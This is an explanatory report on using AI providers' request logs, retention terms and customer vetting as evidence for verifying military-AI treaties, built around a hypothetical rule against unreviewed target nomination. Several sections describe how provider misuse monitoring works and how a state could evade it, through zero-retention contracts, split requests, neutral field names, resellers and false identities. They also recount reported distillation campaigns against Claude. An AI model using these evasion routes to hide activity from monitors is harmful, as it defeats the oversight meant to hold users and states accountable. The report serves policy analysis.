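# AI provider records as treaty evidence, and their loss in air-gapped and open-weight deployments

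## What a verifier needs to know and where a model provider stands

An AI provider is a company that runs a model on its computers and answers requests that customers send over a network. It can record the requests and answers, the account behind each request, the bill, and any alarm from its misuse detectors. Its customers may include armed forces, and the US Department of Defense already uses such services. If states agreed to limit the military use of AI, these records might help outsiders judge whether a state was complying. But the records might be missing where they matter most, because a provider doesn't see the requests if a state runs the model on a classified network with no outside connection, or downloads a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public and runs it on its own machines.

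Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. It requires a rule precise enough to tell what counts as a breach, a party that might break it, evidence about that party's conduct, and a judgement on whether the evidence would expose a breach in time for the others to respond. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set the modest aim of making one side more confident that the other is complying, usually because the first side has a good chance of catching violations.

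Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover, which tries to show that it complies, declares what it is doing, and the Verifier tests that declaration at intervals. Enforcement is a separate step, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and states decide, mainly through the UN Security Council, how to respond to an apparent breach. Refusing an inspection does not protect the Prover, because a treaty can define refusal as a breach of procedure and the other parties may assume it is hiding a more serious one.

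The standard examples of treaty verification come from the Cold War. Under START I, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years, according to the draft treaty and commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better ways of verifying missiles also widened the range of deals open to governments, and one result was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. These agreements relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate independently, whereas AI has no equivalent method for detecting harm before it happens, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). AI chips lack the radioactivity that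 makes nuclear material detectable at a border, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and a request to a model leaves much less behind than a chip does.

### Building a model and using one

Rules on AI can apply to building models or to using them. Building a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in large buildings with a large power supply. Using a model means inference, which is running a trained model to produce an output, and a single inference may take seconds.

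Harack and colleagues consider the use of AI models harder to regulate than their development, and give four reasons. People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment. Checking use exposes more private and secret information than checking development. A small amount of use may do serious damage, so a verifier has to check a large share of all use. Most existing techniques for proving that an inference ran as declared are many times slower than the inference itself.

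The problem is worse when the legitimacy of a request depends on context. A request to find the weak points in a piece of software may be word for word the same whether it comes from a hired security tester or a criminal, and only the tester's use is legitimate. The same difficulty arises in military work. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) list summarising intelligence, labelling satellite imagery and selecting targets among the jobs large language models can do. Two of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They conclude that possessing the technology does not predict how a state intends to use it, which makes lying easier.

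The difference between civilian and military uses of a model lies mostly outside its weights. Suppose a ministry gives a model its supply records and asks which deliveries are late. An army headquarters gives the same model drone footage and intercepted calls, connects it to a tool that writes into a strike-planning queue, and asks for a ranked list. The prompts, tools and databases differ, but an inspector who examined the weights in both offices would find the same file.

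### An invented rule for targeting

A hypothetical "targeting rule", which no treaty contains, illustrates the problem. It forbids parties from letting a general-purpose language model nominate targets for attack without human review.

A verifier would first have to find out whether the state was using such a model in its targeting work, and where every copy was running. The verifier would then need to know what the model produced. A prioritized list of coordinates is a nomination, but a digest of field reports from which an officer later picks a building probably isn't. Last, the verifier would need to know whether a person reviewed the nomination before anyone acted on it, and how thorough that review was. An officer who clicks through a long list in a few minutes has reviewed it in some sense, and a real treaty would have to specify whether such a review is enough.

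A provider's records are much more useful for some of these questions than for others. The text of requests and answers could be strong evidence of whether the model nominated targets, and account data could help connect the requests with a particular ministry or unit. But human review happens in a headquarters, after the answer has left the provider's machines, so the provider will normally know nothing about it unless the approval step runs in software that it also hosts. A verifier who reads the logs six months later may uncover a practice, but too late to prevent the strikes already carried out.

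Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. They estimate that rules on computations in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. For agreements on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years. The targeting rule has features of both categories, because the computation may well take place in a data centre but the customer is an army with strong reasons for secrecy. Harack and colleagues suggest that a military could one day prove that it follows a rule while revealing nothing else, not even where its computers are, but states would first have to build and install the necessary verification hardware.

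### What states have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty is dedicated to autonomous weapons or to language models that propose targets. The closest formal process is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. In October, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate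 an instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed to a quick move to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. Even a strong agreement might not cover the targeting rule, because a model that produces a target list for a staff officer is not obviously an autonomous weapon.

The General Assembly has also taken up military AI more broadly. In December 2025 it voted 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia against, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain. The same month it voted 118 to 9 for a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Both counts are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a separate Russian-sponsored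 resolution on AI that explicitly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

Voluntary declarations are a little more specific. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 non-binding principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The United States and China did not sign. Under one principle, signatories are to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", but each signatory decides for itself when that condition holds.

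The United States and China have a separate dialogue of their own. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established, with a direct channel for warning of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying incidents and nothing close to joint governance. One of them, the China analyst Paul Triolo, said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Company information could then reach the other government,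 but only as a warning that the company's own government had chosen to pass on.

None of these agreements or talks has given a verifier the right to see a provider's records.

### Who runs the model

Whether a provider has any records to show depends on the hosting route, the way in which a user reaches a model. There are six that matter here:

- The developer's own service: the company that trained the model also runs it, and can log every request.
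- A commercial cloud: a cloud company runs the model in its data centres, and the developer may see only what their contract passes back.
- A government cloud: a company still operates the machines, but in facilities reserved for public agencies and under those agencies' rules.
- A classified, air-gapped network: the machines have no link to outside networks, so no record leaves automatically.
- The customer's premises: a supplier installs the model on hardware in the customer's building, and the logs stay there unless the customer sends them out.
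- Open weights on the user's hardware: the user downloads a published model and runs it without any provider.

For each item on the list, whoever runs the inference can hold the record. A request has to reach the machine that does the computing in a form the model can process, and the answer is produced on that same machine, so its operator can copy both. The weights can't replace this record, because running a model does not change them. If a developer got a copy of the weights back from an army after a year of use, it could not read from them what anyone had asked.

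An operator that can observe how a model is used may still log very little, delete logs early, or promise a customer not to look. Confidential computing can also block the operator's view, because it uses chip features that shield a computation even from the people who run the machine. Where one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, each may hold a different part of the records.

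For the targeting rule, the principle means that if the army uses a developer's public service, the record sits with a company that is at least separate from the army. If the model runs on a classified network or the army's own premises, or has open weights, the operator is usually the state itself or a contractor it has cleared, so the Prover keeps the only record of its own conduct.

### How the verification studies treat deployment

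Verification researchers know that how models are used matters, but most of their detailed work is about chips. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring inference difficult but critical to many policy goals. One of their sample questions is whether someone is using a model to make weapons, which is similar to what the targeting rule covers. They set two conditions for answering such a question: the verifier must know of every running copy of the model, and the intended oversight must be applied to each copy. They think the most promising way to meet the first condition is to confine the weights to a few monitored sites that are secure enough to stop insiders from taking them out. A model that its developer serves only from its own data centres might be confined this way. Once the weights are public, the first condition cannot be met. For the second condition, they consider classifiers, programs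 that score requests and answers for signs of a given kind of use, but warn that it may be hard to verify that these are running properly when the other side is trying to cheat.

Baker and colleagues set their threshold at large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. Their scheme therefore mostly excludes small deployments, and they concede that a frontier model may not need a large deployment to be dangerous. Their table of possible rules includes limits on military models, with the caveat that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Picking targets could easily be such an application.

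They also explain why testing publicly available AI products isn't enough for a verifier. These tests miss non-public deployments, such as an operation for cyber attacks. The operator may also recognise the tester and make the model behave well, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal how its makers trained it. Provider records would avoid the problem of recognised testers because they come from customers' real requests, but they wouldn't help with non-public deployments. If an army runs its targeting model elsewhere, even a complete and accurate log of its other requests to the provider won't show how it uses that model.

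*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that this channel has had little attention. The survey sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. On-site inspectors appear in seven, reports on the use of computing power in five, and identity checks on computing providers' customers in two. Providers' request logs do not appear as a category. This is partly because the survey covers agreements that work by controlling hardware, and one of the eight studies, by Scher and Thiergart, does discuss classifiers on inference. But hardware measures are built to find and watch chips, and a verifier cannot learn from a chip count whether the model running on those chips was asked for late deliveries or for targets.

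## What request logs contain and how long they last

Software usually calls a provider's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over a network. The provider's log is its stored record of those calls. The log's value to a verifier depends on what the provider recorded and whether the record still exists when the verifier asks.

### One request, from arrival to deletion

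Suppose a program in an army headquarters sends a model twenty field reports to summarize. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider's server can record the time, the network address the request came from and the model requested. The body of the request contains the prompt and any attached files. The server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for, and counts them.

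The model then produces an answer or a tool call, which is a structured message that specifies a function for the customer's software to run, such as fetching a record from a database. The software runs the function and sends the result back in another request. The log can therefore hold the function's name, inputs and result, although the database itself stays with the customer. A classifier may score the prompt and the answer for signs of misuse. The provider returns the answer, adds the tokens to the bill and later deletes the text.

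OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and responses, from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics, billing and support requests. Its abuse monitoring logs may contain customer content and metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs.

An analyst can learn quite a lot about a state user from metadata alone. The account shows who pays, though finding out who is behind it takes identity checks. A network address may belong to a ministry, or only to a commercial gateway that thousands of customers share. Token counts that show a long input and a short output suggest summarising or sorting. A jump in requests the night before an offensive would also be of interest. But to learn what the army asked, the analyst needs the content, which may name units and places and state the purpose outright.

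The output schema falls between the two. It is a template that lists the fields the model must fill in when a customer requires answers in a fixed format. OpenAI counts it as system data. If an army's schema had fields named "target", "priority" and "weapon", someone without access to any prompts could guess what the tool was for. A careful programmer could prevent this by using neutral names such as "a", "b" and "c".

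Content and metadata may also be stored in different countries. OpenAI lets eligible customers store content in a region they choose, such as India, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, but it may keep system data elsewhere.

### How long the text lasts

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features store content separately. Conversations and uploaded files, for example, stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them.

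Anthropic generally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days on the Gemini API, its service for software developers, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, its service for larger organisations, the usual rule for Google's own models allows prompts to be stored only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and then for up to 90 days, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default, and a defence ministry is more likely than a small firm to have one.

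Treaty inquiries can take longer than providers keep request logs. An Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance 37 months later, in September 2005. If an inquiry into AI targeting took as long, the provider would have deleted ordinary requests from the inquiry's first month about three years before the finding. Anthropic's two-year limit on keeping flagged text would also have passed, and only the classifier scores might be left. A foreign government could tell from those scores that a classifier had detected something, but not what the army had asked for.

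Providers also apply the longer periods mainly to suspected breaches of their own rules. An army whose contract allows intelligence work may break none of those rules, even if its requests break the targeting rule. Those requests would then go unflagged and be deleted on the normal schedule.

A treaty could shorten the gap by requiring parties to order providers to preserve records as soon as another party raises a concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow longer storage where the law requires it. But with a 30-day default, an order would preserve only the requests made in the 30 days before it and those made afterward.

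### Contracts for keeping nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store the prompt or the answer after processing the request. OpenAI offers this to customers it has approved, along with a milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, that keeps content out of the abuse logs but leaves other storage features working. OpenAI still retains images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then store flagged content and let staff read it.

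Foreign governments may also end up with such a contract because of where they want their data stored. An OpenAI customer generally needs approval for one of these controls to keep content in a region outside the United States. A ministry that insists on storing its data in its own country may therefore remove its prompts from OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs as a side effect.

By contrast, in June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for customers who had zero-retention terms for its other models. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and a state espionage campaign may look harmless one request at a time. The same is true of targeting, which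 an army can divide into steps that look routine.

By late November 2026 the retention requirement extended to Fable 5.2, but eligible customers could have zero retention for a limited time, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. This exception is meant to last until customers can adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

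OpenAI has a similar design, called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form only the customer can decrypt, and software checks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the words that caused it, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

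Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want to hold the readable copy of their logs and the keys themselves. For a verifier, this arrangement is close to the worst possible, because the state under suspicion holds both. The provider could at most confirm that a certain kind of alert occurred on a certain day, and only if its detector looked for that kind of activity.

### When a cloud company hosts another company's model

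If a customer uses a model through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, the cloud company may hold the record instead of the model's developer. The table gives the arrangements for their ordinary commercial clouds in 2026, excluding government and classified ones.

| Model and cloud | Who can examine the text | How long it lasts | Can the customer avoid storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, not OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Yes, with Microsoft's approval |
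| Claude Fable, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure machines | At least 30 days | Temporarily, if eligible |
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, not OpenAI | Up to 30 days, if flagged | Eligible customers can request it |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, not Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Until 31 December 2026, if eligible |
| Claude Fable or GPT Astra on Google Cloud | Google and, through automated tools, the developer | Up to 30 days | Sometimes, with the developer's approval |

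Bedrock is Amazon's service for running other companies' models. AWS says it copies each developer's software into accounts the developer can't enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. The developer may learn little beyond the total usage it gets paid for. If a verifier asked OpenAI what an army had requested through Bedrock, OpenAI could truthfully reply that it didn't know.

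On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. When its software detects possible abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), puts the storage period at up to 30 days. Anthropic, by contrast, runs the inference for Claude (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). If Azure hosts the deployment, the retained text stays on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers, usage and billing data go to Anthropic's systems (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*). Two armies using the same cloud could therefore have their prompts stored by different companies.

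"Switching off abuse monitoring" usually means that the provider stops storing prompts. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it stops storing the customer's prompts and having people review them, but its automated systems may still check each request as it passes through. The customer's settings then show "ContentLogging" set to "false". An inspector could use that entry as evidence that Microsoft keeps no prompts for abuse review, but that also means there are no such prompts to inspect.

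On Bedrock, an administrator can forbid retention across a whole organisation. Bedrock then blocks any request to a model that requires retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS stores nothing for older models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the setting, so an army could avoid leaving any text behind by choosing one of those models.

These terms change fast. In June 2026, AWS required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it share their data with the developer. By November, it had stopped sharing the data and was reviewing flagged Fable traffic itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud still tells customers they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both may be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data there. A verifier would need to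 establish which terms applied to a given customer on a given date before inferring anything from a missing log.

### Totals instead of transcripts

A provider may be able to describe how people use a model without showing anyone's conversations. In Clio, a system Anthropic published in 2024, a model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model names each group. The system drops groups that are too small, because these could identify someone, and analysts see the names and totals of the rest. When the researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy.

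Totals can be kept longer than transcripts. Where a contract permits, Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for statistical purposes and keep it beyond the usual period. A state might also accept the release of a few totals even if it would never hand over its prompts.

But the accuracy figure is of limited use to a verifier, because the requests that matter may be rare. Suppose a ministry sends 100,000 requests a month and 50 of them ask the model to nominate targets. If the system put 6 per cent of all requests in the wrong group, it would make 6,000 errors, 120 times the number of nominations. It could put the 50 in a group about geography, or put a batch of harmless sorting tasks in a group about targeting. Even if it classified all 50 correctly, the minimum group size might remove them. The test conversations were also artificial, and nobody in them was trying to disguise a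 topic.

Totals could support a broad claim, such as that a ministry's use is mostly translation and office work. If they showed a large group of requests about ranking military objects, the verifier would have grounds to ask for more information. But the targeting rule forbids even one unreviewed nomination, and totals can't show that there were none.

### The targeting rule in a log

Consider an invented planning tool in an army headquarters. It keeps its map database on the army's own computers and sends a provider three separate requests, all with the same API key. The full log might look like this:

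| Time | Prompt, in short | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Summarise these 20 field reports | 11,800 | 420 |
| 09:14:31 | Convert nine grid references to latitude and longitude | 260 | 240 |
| 09:15:10 | Rank items A to I using the scores and weights supplied | 610 | 150 |

An analyst with the full text could connect the three requests, because they came from one account within about a minute and the second and third both concern nine things. The reports would probably show that the customer is military and where it is operating, and the coordinates would give nine exact locations. The analyst could reasonably suspect that the army was using the model to put those locations in order.

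The ranking might be for shelling the places listed, but it might equally be for sending drones to look at them or for evacuating them. The third prompt contains only letters and scores, and the table that links item C to a particular bridge is in the army's database. If the prompt had included the words "rank by military value and ease of attack", the log would come close to proving a nomination, but the tool's programmer decides whether to send those words to the provider.

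Human review leaves no entry in the log, but the time between a ranking and a strike can limit how long a review could have lasted. Suppose satellite images and witness accounts show an explosion at the first-ranked location at 09:19. Any review of that ranking took less than four minutes, unless the army had already ordered the strike for other reasons. If the explosion came two days later, an officer might have studied the list for hours or never opened it.

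Under a zero-retention contract the provider would not keep the text, and under a 30-day default it would delete the text after a month. The analyst would then have only an account, three timestamps and six token counts. A supply office that summarises delivery reports, converts addresses and ranks nine depots by urgency could produce much the same figures.

The army could hide the sequence even while the logs still existed. It could send the reports to one provider and the ranking to another, so that neither held all three requests. Or it could do the last two steps itself, since ordinary software can convert coordinates and sort lists. The provider would then see only a request to summarise reports. This version might not even break the targeting rule, because a simple formula on the army's own computer would have set the order, based on whatever the model included in its summary.

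## Account vetting and the state behind the customer

A request log can show which account sent a prompt, but the verifier needs to know which state, if any, is behind that account. Account vetting is how a provider checks who a customer is and who is behind it. In 2026 these checks ranged from asking for an email address and a payment card to a joint review by the provider and the US government. Most customers went through only the lighter checks.

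### What each check proves

An ordinary account requires little more than an email address and a way to pay. These show that someone controls a mailbox and can use a card, which may belong to somebody else. An address at a ministry's domain is better evidence of a link to the state, because the ministry decides who gets one, but an official who wants to stay unnoticed can sign up with a private address.

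The next level is an identity document, which OpenAI may require before it opens certain products or models to a customer. It accepts only an original, physical, government-issued ID with a name, date of birth and photograph, and may ask for a selfie to compare with the photograph, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic asks for much the same, but an outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the ID and selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform but does not store the images itself, so a treaty verifier trying to learn who opened an account might need Persona's files.

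An on-camera identity check shows that a person had a particular document, but not who employs that person. A government that wanted to hide a purchase could also issue a genuine passport in an invented name.

To verify a company, OpenAI asks for its legal name, address and, in some cases, tax or registration number. It may compare these with official registers, screen the company for risk and ask for proof that the applicant can act for the company. These checks provide good evidence that the company exists, but a register entry may not show who ultimately owns it or whom it works for. An organisation that fails the check can keep the access it already had, so OpenAI's customers include some it tried and failed to verify.

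### Special programmes for hacking skills

OpenAI and Anthropic apply their most demanding checks to customers who do computer security work, where the same skill can protect a network or break into it. Approved customers get models that refuse fewer security requests. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI set out the principle that access should grow with trust and validation. Its programme is Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table gives both programmes' terms in late 2026.

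| Level of access | Who can get it | Work it is for | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, checking and fixing software flaws | Individuals: ID, paid plan and hardware security key. Organisations: details of their work and plans |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced security tests, research into software flaws | Details of the organisation, its skills and its plans |
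| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis | ID or company details, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Also proof of the team's competence, and background checks on staff |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems |

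A hardware security key is a physical device that the user needs to sign in. It makes it more likely that the person using the account is the one OpenAI approved, not someone who stole the password.

On OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, the question that would most interest a treaty verifier is whether the applicant is a government entity or is applying in direct support of work for one. Under the programme's contract terms as of August 2026, the customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any important change. OpenAI treats a false answer as a material breach and can cut off access. Approved government users may do only defensive work for an approved mission, and contractors may use the government programme only in support of that mission. OpenAI would therefore hold a signed statement of who the customer is and what it wants the model for. However,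 the statement is the customer's own account, and OpenAI concedes on the form that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

Anthropic asks for more outside proof. Its *Cyber Verification Program* requires a government red team (a group authorized to attack its own side's systems to find weak points) to give its name, leader and approximate size. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign ministry that applied would be describing its red team to the US government.

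Vetting records can also be wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after it found a technical fault in its verification process, and told the account holders to reapply.

These programmes would do little for the targeting rule, because an army would have no reason to join them for its planning work. Summarising field reports and ranking a list don't require hacking skills, so the headquarters could use an ordinary account and face only the ordinary checks.

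### Bans by country and owner

Providers also refuse customers because of their location or ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on unsupported regions, which include China, to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the same rule covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

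Indirect ownership can be hard to trace. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Dubai. Multiplying the stakes gives 36 per cent, which is under the limit, but the Chinese company can outvote the other owners at both steps. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably still exclude the Dubai firm. However, Anthropic would first have to learn of both stakes, and the firm's registration number doesn't show who owns it.

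The ban is a term of Anthropic's contracts, and customers have got round it. In July 2026 Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Ant Financial had given employees Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through connections that hide the user's location. Other Chinese companies got access through foreign subsidiaries on Microsoft's cloud. None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law. Anthropic had begun to look for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, but Beijing and Singapore keep the same time, so the time zone alone wouldn't distinguish Ant's Chinese staff from its Singapore staff. OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions that summer,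 according to IT Brief New Zealand.

A ban of this kind can also deprive a verifier of evidence. If China joined a treaty containing the targeting rule, a Chinese army unit still couldn't open a Claude account in its own name. Any use by the unit would be under a false identity, so Anthropic would have no accurate record of it.

Governments could instead require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The US Commerce Department proposed this in January 2024 for companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of that year, so these requirements had not taken effect. The proposal would have covered an army that ran its own copy of a model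 on rented machines, but probably not one that sent prompts to a model run by somebody else.

### How an army might buy access

The headquarters with the planning tool could get its model under the ministry's name, through a contractor or reseller, or under a false identity.

If the ministry buys openly and passes the checks, the provider can document the ministry's legal name and the official who applied, which would be strong evidence that the state holds the account. These records might not show whether a prompt came from the targeting staff or the supply office, because both could use the same account. OpenAI ties approval for its cyber programme to particular API keys and individual users, and a treaty could require the same for military accounts.

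A contractor may be a real company with accurate papers that don't mention the army. The question on OpenAI's Daybreak form would reveal the connection if the contractor answered truthfully. Anthropic lets approved security firms serve clients through a "managed service", in which the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only the finished work. The firm must explain how the service runs and what its customers receive, but Anthropic's list of what to prepare doesn't include the customers' names. A verifier would need the firm's contract with the army to connect the two.

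When a reseller passes on access, the provider may see many people's requests under one account. OpenAI forbids resale under Daybreak, so it has grounds to close a reseller's account, but the ban doesn't identify the reseller's customers. An informal reseller may keep no customer records, or may be in a country outside the treaty. Cloud companies that host other developers' models do keep their own customer records, but OpenAI has said that it has less direct visibility into users and their purposes on such platforms, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Anthropic reduces this problem in its cyber programme by requiring cloud customers to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it.

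A customer using a false identity may submit documents that are consistent with one another but identify the wrong person. The provider then has to rely on traces the customer didn't mean to leave, such as a network address, a payment card that also pays for other accounts, or the hours when requests arrive.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

A commercial dispute shows how much such traces can reveal. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

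The companies reached Claude through services that resell access. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A single prompt, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, could look harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

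Anthropic then linked the accounts to companies by comparing network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through the metadata. Moonshot's campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges, and the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's had over 13 million, and its timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

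Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions. But it described its evidence without publishing the addresses, metadata or payment records, so outsiders can't repeat the work. It also competes with the accused companies and used the same post to argue for export controls, which it has consistently favoured, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI had made a similar allegation to a US House committee the week before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* judged that Anthropic had explained its accusation in more detail than US companies such as OpenAI had.

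An army would be harder to find by these methods. Copying a model takes a huge number of similar requests, but the planning tool sends only three per list. Even if it produced a list every hour, it would send about 26,000 requests a year, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's total. Armies also don't publish product plans that an analyst could match against the traffic. Anthropic's evidence led to companies, so a verifier would still have to show that a company was acting for its government.

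In September Anthropic made broader accusations, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News. Anthropic named seven Chinese labs, said their methods included using stolen credit cards and API keys, and attributed 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba. If that figure is right, the operation was about nine times the size of the February campaigns combined.

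Anthropic also claimed that Chinese labs had secretly sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. Some of those prompts exposed sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If so, Anthropic's logs could contain a ministry's requests without the ministry knowing that it was using Claude. The text might be good evidence that someone had asked for a list of targets, but the account would belong to a customer that a lab had invented.

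### Declared and undeclared accounts

A treaty could require each party to declare every account its armed forces use. If a leak tied an undeclared account to those forces, the verifier could report a breach without reading any prompts, even if the provider had already deleted them.

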